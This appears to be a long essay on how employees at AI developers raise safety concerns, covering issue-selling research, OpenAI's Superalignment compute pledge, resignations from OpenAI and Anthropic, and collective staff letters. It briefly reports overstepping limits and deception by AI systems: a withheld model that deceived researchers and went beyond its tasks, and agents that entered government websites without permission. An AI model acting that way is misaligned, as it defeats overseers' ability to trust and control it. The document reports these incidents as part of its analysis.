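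If the engineer waits for Thursday's meeting, she will be making her case at the worst moment, when everyone has already planned for the launch. On Monday she could have spoken to her manager privately, which would have let him change the plan without embarrassment but left no record if he did nothing. A memo to the company's safety committee would leave a record, though her manager might feel she had gone behind his back. She could also ask the friend who designed the tests to join her. Two people are harder to dismiss than one, but he might agree only to a milder request than she wants to make.

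MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarizes a 2001 study by Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, who asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital about their successful and unsuccessful attempts to win top managers' attention. Some had presented an issue as a business plan or tied it to another goal, and others had involved peers and superiors. They also described learning the subject before raising it, using official channels, and judging when to persist or bring in other people. The managers relied on memory and all worked at one hospital, so the study shows what they believe works, which may differ from what does.

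People who raise issues also study the managers they hope to persuade. In the 1997 paper *Reading the Wind* (not the study of leaders' emotions with the same title), middle managers described what makes a situation favorable for raising an issue. They most often named top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Silence can be hard to interpret, because an employee who is waiting for a better moment looks just like one who has given up, and she may not know which she is doing. In either case, her concern can't affect a model's release if the model comes out before she speaks.

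Skill at winning support for an issue seems to develop slowly. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed employees of a high-tech manufacturer for six years as they tried to get environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. Their tactics changed a good deal as they learned from earlier attempts and gradually built up assets they could use. If a company reorganizes its safety team every year, the team may never have time to develop this skill.

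### Moral and business language

Framing is probably the hardest choice for someone whose concern is moral. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes two people who framed their concerns differently. A machine learning researcher feared that his project to identify people in photographs would lead to bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few staff for such a difficult project, and persuaded them to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. The other person worried that a job-matching app did not vet employers properly, and quoted the organization's code of ethics when urging senior managers to investigate or slow down. A director told this person, "your career here is like pretty much over."

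Two cases can't show which kind of language works better, but they show a drawback of each. The first researcher got his way without convincing anyone that surveillance was a problem. If the company later hired more staff, his argument would no longer apply. The second person's objection was impossible to misunderstand, but that person seems to have suffered for making it.

People who argue for safety work in business terms also have to meet business standards of proof. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed a man they call James, a former intern at a technology company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. James did not think he saw any evidence that strong while he was there. Employees need data before anyone takes a concern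 seriously, and that data is harder to provide when it must be about revenue.

A mission may make moral language less risky. David Mayer and colleagues reported in 2019 that moral language could win more support from managers than economic language if the seller connected it to the organization's own values. If this holds at AI developers, the engineer might do best by quoting a safety promise her company has published, since her managers could hardly call it naive. But in the job-matching case, the seller quoted the organization's own code and it didn't help.

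### What responsible-AI staff ran into

Most interview research on people who try to make AI less harmful covers "responsible AI" staff, who work on issues such as fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology and consulting firms. Many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may miss the people least free to speak.

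Colleagues were mostly friendly to these staff, and product teams often said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and they had launch dates to meet. One former engineer said that "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch over an ethical issue. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Companies judged people on measures such as revenue or monthly users, and preventing a harm did not raise either. Reorganizations also broke up the relationships that the staff relied on. James, for example, had three bosses in three months.

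The staff had no authority to stop a launch, so they had to persuade people one at a time. One woman learned each team's jargon, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", and told engineers that she was there to help them make a better product. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he could see himself having to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem surfaced near a launch. Ali and colleagues concluded that companies had left individuals to bear the risk of objecting, and that people from marginalized backgrounds bore more of it.

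A few interviewees worked at companies where an early assessment could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval, and they generally liked this formal process. At other companies, employees could be almost unaware of responsible-AI work. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about it, and only one of the six who answered had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

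In 2022, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about ethical concerns with any kind of software, and interviewed 21 of them. Participants had more trouble resolving a concern when it threatened more of the business. Because they were volunteers, the study can't show how common such concerns are.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
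| A bug | Faulty simulations of construction cranes | The company investigated at once and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Rounding off locations in a way that could deny people insurance | The client did not care, and a manager threatened to fire the engineer |
| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | No change to the code could have resolved the concern |
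| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The engineer's odd runs could belong in the first row or the third. If a week's work can fix them, they are a bug, and her company will probably be glad to hear about it. If they mean nobody can trust the model to work unsupervised, they threaten the product. She therefore has good reason to present them as a bug even when she suspects something worse. Managers who hear only about a bug may reasonably decide to fix it after the launch.

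More recent research finds some improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, and the work had become more professional and routine, but many still lacked training and organizational support. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that companies now formally assign this work to many employees, whereas it used to depend often on self-motivated advocates, but that research still frequently finds leaders pushing back. Reorganizations also remain a problem. A manager interviewed for *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) found an expert who could help make the team's AI product usable for disabled people, then lost that contact to a reorganization and layoffs.

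Other developers may be reluctant to support safety teams. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74 percent of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. More than half had regretted the social impact of something they had worked on. People tend to overestimate how readily they would refuse an unethical request, as the Dutch and Italian students did, so the share who would actually build the feature could be higher.

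Nearly all this research relies on practitioners' accounts of their own work, and people in any department may feel that their work deserves more support. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. Safety teams at frontier AI developers also have some advantages over the people in these studies. Their chief executives talk about catastrophe in public, and OpenAI's written rules require a review of severe risks before a release.

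### The 20 percent pledge

One safety team at OpenAI began with a public promise of resources. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would devote to the problem, over that period, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by the time of the announcement.

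Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with Leike's team, that it had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

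Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly, it might have been worth less than it sounded. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge would come to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 750 over the four years. The team's 20 units would be under 3 percent of that total, and its 5 units in the final year would be about 1 percent of that year's use. The announcement also did not say how much the team would get each year, so leaders could refuse a request in the first year and still say that the compute was coming.

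In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". If that refers to all of OpenAI's compute, the amount is larger, but many more people would share it. The company could reach 20 percent by counting the tests and filters its products need anyway, while giving very little to research on controlling future models.

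Outsiders know little about how much compute safety teams receive now. None of the leading developers seems to publish a regular, audited figure, and such a figure would mean little without an agreed definition of safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both safety work and product work. OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models in September 2026 shows that the company will sometimes give up progress for safety, but not what resources its safety teams have. It would be more useful to know what share of those teams' compute requests the company granted and how long the teams waited.

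### Researchers who are expensive to lose

Some employees can get their way without a budget or a formal role in decisions because they are hard to replace. Several of the engineers Widder and colleagues studied had refused work or threatened to quit. One, who worked on hospital software, told his manager to write him up or fire him because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update, and management reconsidered. Another turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. A third was the only person on his project with serious programming skills, and he doubted that it could have survived if he had left. Engineers with families to support or work visas tied to their jobs were less free to make such threats.

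The same logic may help explain what happened at OpenAI in the fall of 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was an early supporter of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). He and his wife had promised it $50 million, and it was campaigning against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Some OpenAI researchers openly criticized the group. Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to give it a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credited employees with the change, drawing on internal Slack messages.

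Researchers and other staff also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An investor in the company said that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

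OpenAI said instead that its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Curi reports that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and that some regulation had come to look inevitable. They might have changed course without pressure from staff, though perhaps later.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a company might listen to some employees and not others. Suppose that losing a star researcher would cost the company $50 million in delays, and that each of its twenty stars has a 10 percent chance of leaving over some issue. The company should then be willing to spend up to $100 million to satisfy them. Now suppose that an engineer wants to delay a launch by a week because of a concern about the model. If she is just as likely to leave and replacing her would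 cost $500,000, the company should spend only up to $50,000 to keep her. The delay could easily cost more than that, so a company that considered only the cost of losing her would go ahead with the launch. This calculation leaves out the most important consideration, which is whether she is right about the model.

The donation is also weak evidence of power over safety decisions. The money was Brockman's own, so giving in cost OpenAI nothing and saved him $25 million. The Superalignment team had asked for chips that OpenAI badly wanted for itself. Leike was also hard to replace, and a rival hired him within weeks of his leaving, yet he could not get the chips. Perhaps leaders in 2024 thought that losing people who worked on a distant problem would hurt less than losing those training the next model. By 2026 the critics were more numerous and the public was more worried, so a similar request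 might do better today. The reporting on Brockman's donation doesn't show whether it would, because nobody in that dispute was asking for compute.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Delaying a release is a more expensive concession. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The reason was concerns "voiced by its researchers", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen just short of the company's standard. The model was more persistent at tasks than before, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would take unauthorized actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had canceled the release, expected in October, rather than delayed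 it. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

These problems are similar to the engineer's, so it would be useful to know who raised them and how, but that information isn't in the public accounts. "Researchers" could mean safety staff who reported test results as part of their job, the people who trained the model, or a few well-known scientists whom OpenAI could not risk losing. Jain was the spokesperson, so her own staff were plausibly involved, but a company might have its head of safety announce such a decision no matter who prompted it.

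Whoever it was had good timing. The pause in training had begun a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by getting into government websites without permission. Altman was calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model known to deceive its testers would have been unusually embarrassing that week, so the test results may have had more effect than they would have in a quieter month.

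If safety staff stopped the release through the ordinary review, the case is good evidence that a safety team can win a dispute that costs the company money without help from famous colleagues. If prominent researchers stopped it by threatening to leave, the case shows that their bargaining power extends well beyond political donations. Until someone describes how OpenAI made the decision, the case supports only the conclusion that objections from inside the company mattered.

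The engineer may do best to borrow influence. She could show her odd runs to a senior researcher before the meeting and ask him to come along, forming the sort of coalition Dutton and Ashford had in mind. A manager who would dismiss her might listen to someone a rival company would readily hire. But she would then depend on that researcher's interests as well as her own evidence, and a scientist who cares most about election spending may not make time for a few false reports in a test log.

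## What resignations from AI developers show

If a rival would hire a scientist, her managers listen to her partly because she could leave. But once she has left, she can't object at the next release meeting. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this tension in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and much later research on why dissatisfied employees quit or complain builds on it.

### Leaving, complaining and staying

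Hirschman described two ways an organization finds out that it is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers easily notice when people leave but may not know why. Complaints come with an explanation, but they take more effort and managers can ignore them.

The option of leaving can strengthen voice or weaken it. Managers take a complaint more seriously if they believe the speaker would really leave and that losing her would hurt. An engineer with an offer from another lab can make such a threat. But people who can leave easily may not bother to complain, and those who care most about quality often leave first. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. He concluded that the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, while public money protected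 the railway from the loss of their business.

Resignations could cost a safety team its critics. Suppose three members of a ten-person team would each object to a doubtful release 60 percent of the time, and the other seven would each object 10 percent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.4^3 × 0.9^7, or about 97 percent. If the three resign and the company replaces them with people like the other seven, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Managers would hear fewer objections and might conclude that the models had become safer.

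Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives them time to complain first. It can also make their threats to resign more effective, because managers know that a loyal member wouldn't leave over something small, though a member who would never resign has no threat to make.

Hirschman also noticed that people can't always escape a problem by leaving. Someone who stops buying a bad brand of car no longer has to drive one, but an official who resigns from a government heading for war could still die in the war. He therefore has a reason to stay and limit the damage. That reason seems stronger as things get worse, so he may never leave. Hirschman saw how easily people could deceive themselves this way, but he also thought that when a powerful government is on a dangerous course, the world needs "a measure of spinelessness" among that government's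 wiser officials, so that some still have influence when a crisis comes. Employees who expect AI to cause a catastrophe are in a similar position, because resigning wouldn't protect them from it.

### Giving up without leaving

In the 1980s Caryl Rusbult, Dan Farrell and other researchers added a fourth response, neglect, in which people stay but stop making an effort. They classified each response as active or passive, and as helping or harming the relationship with the employer. The table includes examples of what the engineer with the odd test runs might do.

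| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps the relationship** | Voice: she asks for another week of testing | Loyalty: she says nothing and trusts the company to fix the problem |
| **Harms the relationship** | Exit: she resigns | Neglect: she stays but stops looking closely at odd runs |

"Loyalty" in this scheme means waiting patiently for things to improve, whereas Hirschman meant attachment to the organization. Loyal and neglectful employees may both stay quiet in a release meeting, so a manager would have trouble telling them apart. The labels also reflect the employer's interests, since a resignation that embarrasses a company might be good for the public.

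People can withdraw mentally and stop voicing criticism long before they resign. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting Before Leaving*, surveyed managers at a restaurant chain about their bosses, their attachment to the company and their intention to leave. Those with worse relationships with their bosses were more detached, and detached people spoke up less. Someone about to leave may no longer think the company is worth the effort of objecting, even though she has less to lose by it. However, the survey can't show whether the detachment or the silence came first. An employee whose boss ignores her might stop speaking up and start job-hunting in the same week.

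### When leaving meant promising not to criticize

Outsiders learn more from a resignation if the person who resigned is free to explain it. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity.

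The engineer who resigns after 18 months would expect to keep her 18,000 vested shares, worth about $1.6 million at the price used earlier. Under OpenAI's terms, she could have lost those too unless she promised to stay quiet for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign even though he believed refusing would cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

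Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also removed the promise not to criticize the company from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from that promise. The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

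OpenAI may well never have enforced the terms, but departing staff couldn't know that it wouldn't, so the threat could have silenced them anyway. Nobody can therefore conclude much from how few departing staff criticized OpenAI before May 2024. The terms would also have hidden problems from remaining colleagues, who might have learned from a public explanation that others shared their doubts.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

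Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026. He did not work on a safety team. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a thread in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but believed the race rationale, that they must build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

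Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, a company's public tone may be a poor guide to what its staff believe. He wanted American labs to agree to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should stay quiet or "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

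Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Mills that employees' equity doesn't begin to vest until they have stayed six months, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the shares makes it less likely that he was exaggerating for money, though it has no bearing on whether he was right. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he had criticized just as harshly.

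Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation is therefore not an example of managers burying a warning about a particular model. It is also weak evidence that managers never would, because four months gave him little time to see difficult decisions. In his thread, he does not mention first raising his concerns with managers at either company.

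Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic agreed with much of what the resigning researcher wrote. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies continue developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

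Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about a week before Coxon resigned. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building. MPR News reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about Coxon's resignation. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

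These statements make pluralistic ignorance an unlikely explanation for whatever silence there is about catastrophic risk at Anthropic. Employees can hardly believe they are alone in worrying when the head of alignment science expresses the same worry publicly. Coxon described something closer to the resigned silence that Pinder and Harlos called acquiescence. He told Time there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted the race as a fact and tried to do their own work as safely as possible. They were still working hard, so this wasn't neglect. But people who think the race is inevitable have little reason to argue against it, even if they feel safe speaking up.

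### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

Robinson's case is different because he stayed long enough to see many decisions. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay The Atlantic published on October 3, 2026, he wrote that this tenure made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. If so, few of his colleagues could have compared how OpenAI handled a recent launch with how it handled one in 2023. That is a drawback if the company is getting used to problems, as NASA did with damaged O-rings.

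Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He gave the breach of Hugging Face as one example. He thought his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company could not take enough care while rushing from launch to launch.

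He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Dissent needs backups too, so that a dangerous release doesn't go ahead because one tired engineer failed to speak up in a meeting. But engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a new model might, so AI developers may not know which backups they need.

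OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It had just suspended training of its strongest models and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could point to some recent restraint. A defender of trial and error could say that the canceled release shows the method working, since tests found the problem before the public had the model. Robinson could answer that nobody caught the Hugging Face breach in time.

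Robinson complained mostly about haste and a habit of fixing things after they break. He didn't accuse his managers of punishing people who objected, and the news reports did not connect his departure with OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers around the same time. A company can have a poor safety culture in his sense and still have high psychological safety, because its staff may freely point out problems that nobody has time to fix.

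### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, called on researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. Bengio rejected the argument that each company must win because only it would use the technology morally. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asked readers whether they were doing the same.

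Bengio was also recruiting. He directs his readers to nonprofits such as LawZero, which he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Like Amodei, Bengio has an interest in his own answer, but his advice is also more practical because researchers who leave would have somewhere to continue their work.

The first argument for staying is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, as Bengio concedes. They can test a model before its release and object while it can still be changed. If they resign, someone less worried may take over their work. Benton described colleagues who felt torn between letting less conscientious people replace them and risking contributing to enormous harm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, moved in the opposite direction to Coxon. He joined Anthropic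 to help design the character of its AI, Claude, as he explained in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

Hubinger shows how candid someone who stays can be. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that it was not clearly on track to have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon and Hubinger as people who saw the same trap and made opposite choices. Nobody can dismiss Hubinger's warning as out of date or as the complaint of a disgruntled former employee, which gives it an advantage over a warning from someone who left.

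Hirschman's ideas complicate both sides of the dispute without settling it. If threats to leave strengthen voice, researchers have the most influence while they are still employed and clearly willing to go. The OpenAI researchers who criticized Greg Brockman's political donations were in that position. Someone who follows Bengio's advice and simply resigns gives up this bargaining power. Researchers who threatened to leave together by a certain date unless their company met specific conditions might achieve more, at least if the company could not replace them quickly.

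Hirschman's prediction that the most alert members leave first also counts against Bengio's advice, and OpenAI's history partly supports the prediction. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought people had been "individually giving up" and described a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research about the risks. When Johannes Heidecke left as OpenAI's head of safety systems, Gizmodo suggested that the company kept losing its safety leaders. It listed earlier departures, including Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for general AI, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health.

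People inside OpenAI objected to GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, so those departures had not left the company without critics. Either enough worried people had stayed or the company had hired new ones. The canceled release doesn't show how much internal criticism OpenAI lost, because nobody knows what the departed staff would have objected to had they stayed.

The effect of resignations also depends on who leaves. The Nigerian railway could ignore its lost customers because it had other money. An AI developer might similarly lose several safety researchers without slowing down, whereas losing many of the people who train its models would slow it down a lot. Bengio addressed researchers in general, but those most likely to think he meant them may be the ones who test models and raise objections. If only they left, the company would move just as fast with fewer people to check its work. If the same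 number left from pretraining, Coxon's field, the company could slow down and still have those people.

People who stay face the trap that Hirschman described, in which every new danger becomes another reason to remain. A safety researcher might stay after one bad release because she expects to be needed even more at the next one, and then reason the same way again. She could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as a release that went ahead despite a serious unexplained test result, and showing the list to a friend outside the company. She could also check whether her objections have changed anything. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed. Their colleagues knew them as doubters, listened politely, and discounted what they said, while the doubters felt they had done their duty.

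Coxon's resignation drew attention to his claims, and support from colleagues who had stayed made them harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier departures or joint statements over safety at these companies since 2023, and listed Hubinger's public support among the things that set Coxon's resignation apart. Benton also left, but for METR, where he could assess AI companies from outside. He thought this mattered because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. But METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outside assessor may depend on the company for access and be unable to stop a release.

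### Reading a resignation

A few prominent departures are weak evidence of how most employees feel. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees. If 10 percent left in an ordinary year, that would be 530 people, and a handful of public statements would come from about 1 percent of them. People who explain their departures publicly are probably unusually worried or confident, or have enough money to take the risk. Others may leave for the same reasons and say nothing, while many surely leave for better pay or a shorter commute.

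Even a public statement may not give a clear motive. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a note that referred to poets and warned that the world faced dangers beyond AI. *'World in peril'* reports that many commentators suggested compromises on safety may have prompted him to go, but this was a guess. When Brundage left OpenAI, he said he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, which might be a criticism of the company or simply a preference for a different kind of job. Someone who is both worried about extinction and tired of her manager may not know which made her resign.

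People who resign differ in whether they raised concerns inside the company and in how managers responded. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Jan Leike left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leaders for "quite some time", which makes his a fairly clear case of voice that failed. Coxon may never have tried to change Anthropic from within, and he had little chance to in four months. Someone else might win an argument about one release and still leave because she thinks the company will lose the next one. To learn whether managers ignored a person who resigned, an outsider would need to know what she raised, whom she told and what they did about it. It would also help to know what happened to colleagues who raised similar concerns and stayed.

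Suppose the engineer says "looks good to me" on Thursday, resigns on Friday and publishes an essay about her odd test runs. Readers would probably assume that her company had refused to listen. But her manager, who had asked whether anyone objected, would first learn about the runs from the essay.

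## What collective employee letters show

An engineer who doesn't want to object alone, or to resign and explain why afterwards, can ask colleagues to sign a letter with her. Staff at Google and other AI developers have signed such letters repeatedly since 2018, on subjects from military contracts to who should run the company. Signing together makes it safer to disagree with an employer, but employees who don't want to sign can also face pressure once most of their colleagues have, and refusing can become risky.

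### Safety in numbers

Signing a letter is less risky when many others sign, because a company that can fire one objector without much trouble can't fire hundreds and carry on as before. If managers are willing to punish five signers, each person's risk is 50 percent when ten people sign and below 1 percent when 700 do.

Having an ally also makes people more willing to trust their own judgment. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, volunteers made the mistake only about a quarter as often.

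A letter can also reveal agreement that people have been hiding. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak. This concealment, which he called preference falsification, can make a government look unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger, and support may then collapse. He later used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them.

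Employees can falsify their preferences too, although an office is not a dictatorship and most of them can leave. An engineer who tells a release meeting "looks good to me" while privately worrying is doing this, and some of the people nodding along may be as well. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people don't like falsifying their preferences, and that how much it burdens them varies. Some will therefore stop pretending much sooner than others.

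### A hundred people and one missing signature

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He showed how much can depend on the differences between people's thresholds.

Suppose 100 employees privately agree with a letter, but each will sign only after a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each number. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to sign. Their two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

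Now suppose the person with threshold 1 is a little more cautious and has a threshold of 2. The first person still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the letter gets one signature. The average threshold has barely changed, from 49.50 to 49.51, and everybody still agrees with the letter. But a manager who sees one name instead of 100 will think he has a single unhappy employee rather than a revolt.

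Signatures can also overstate agreement. Suppose only 40 of the 100 agree with the letter, and their thresholds run from 0 to 39. The other 60 disagree but would rather sign than be noticed for not signing, and their thresholds run from 40 to 99. All 100 still sign, although most disagree with the letter. Both high and low signature counts are therefore poor measures of private opinion.

Real thresholds are less tidy than this, and people probably care more about whether their friends have signed than about the total number of signatures. But the example shows how what happens to a letter could depend on chance, such as whether one willing person is on holiday.

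Organizers can reduce the effect of such accidents by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed. Suppose they promise to publish only if they reach 50 names. In the group that got stuck at one, everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can now sign safely, because the letter will appear with at least 49 other names or not at all. Exactly 50 people have thresholds that low, so the letter comes out with 50 names, and the other 50 employees then join one at a time. This would help people who agree but are afraid to go first, but not people who disagree and feel pressured to sign, who would need a secret ballot.

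### Five letters

The table compares five letters by staff of AI developers. Shares of staff are approximate where the companies' size at the time is uncertain.

| Letter | Demand | Addressed to | Names | Number and share of staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | Stop helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage | Google's management | Signed inside the company | Thousands, or a few percent | Google did not renew the contract |
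| OpenAI staff on Sam Altman, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | OpenAI's board | Named | 747 of 770, or 97 percent | Altman returned within days |
| Current and former staff on the right to warn, June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns about risk, in public if necessary | Frontier AI developers | Seven named, six anonymous | 13, including four current OpenAI staff (under 1 percent) | OpenAI pointed to channels it already had |
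| Google and OpenAI staff on the Pentagon dispute, February 2026 | Refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Both companies' leaders | About half named at first | Nearly 900 by March, a small share | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| Staff of several developers on pacing AI, July 2026 | Support tools for slowing AI development | The US government | Named | 1,171, share unknown | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

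The share of staff who signed does not explain which letters succeeded. The 2018 letter against Project Maven is the clearest case of employees prevailing over their managers, and only a few percent of Google's staff signed it. In 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter that failed to get what it demanded. The later dispute shows how much the Maven letter's success depended on conditions at the time.

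### Google and the Pentagon, eight years apart

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage and help choose targets. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google's management resisted at first but then let the contract lapse, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025, less than seven years later.

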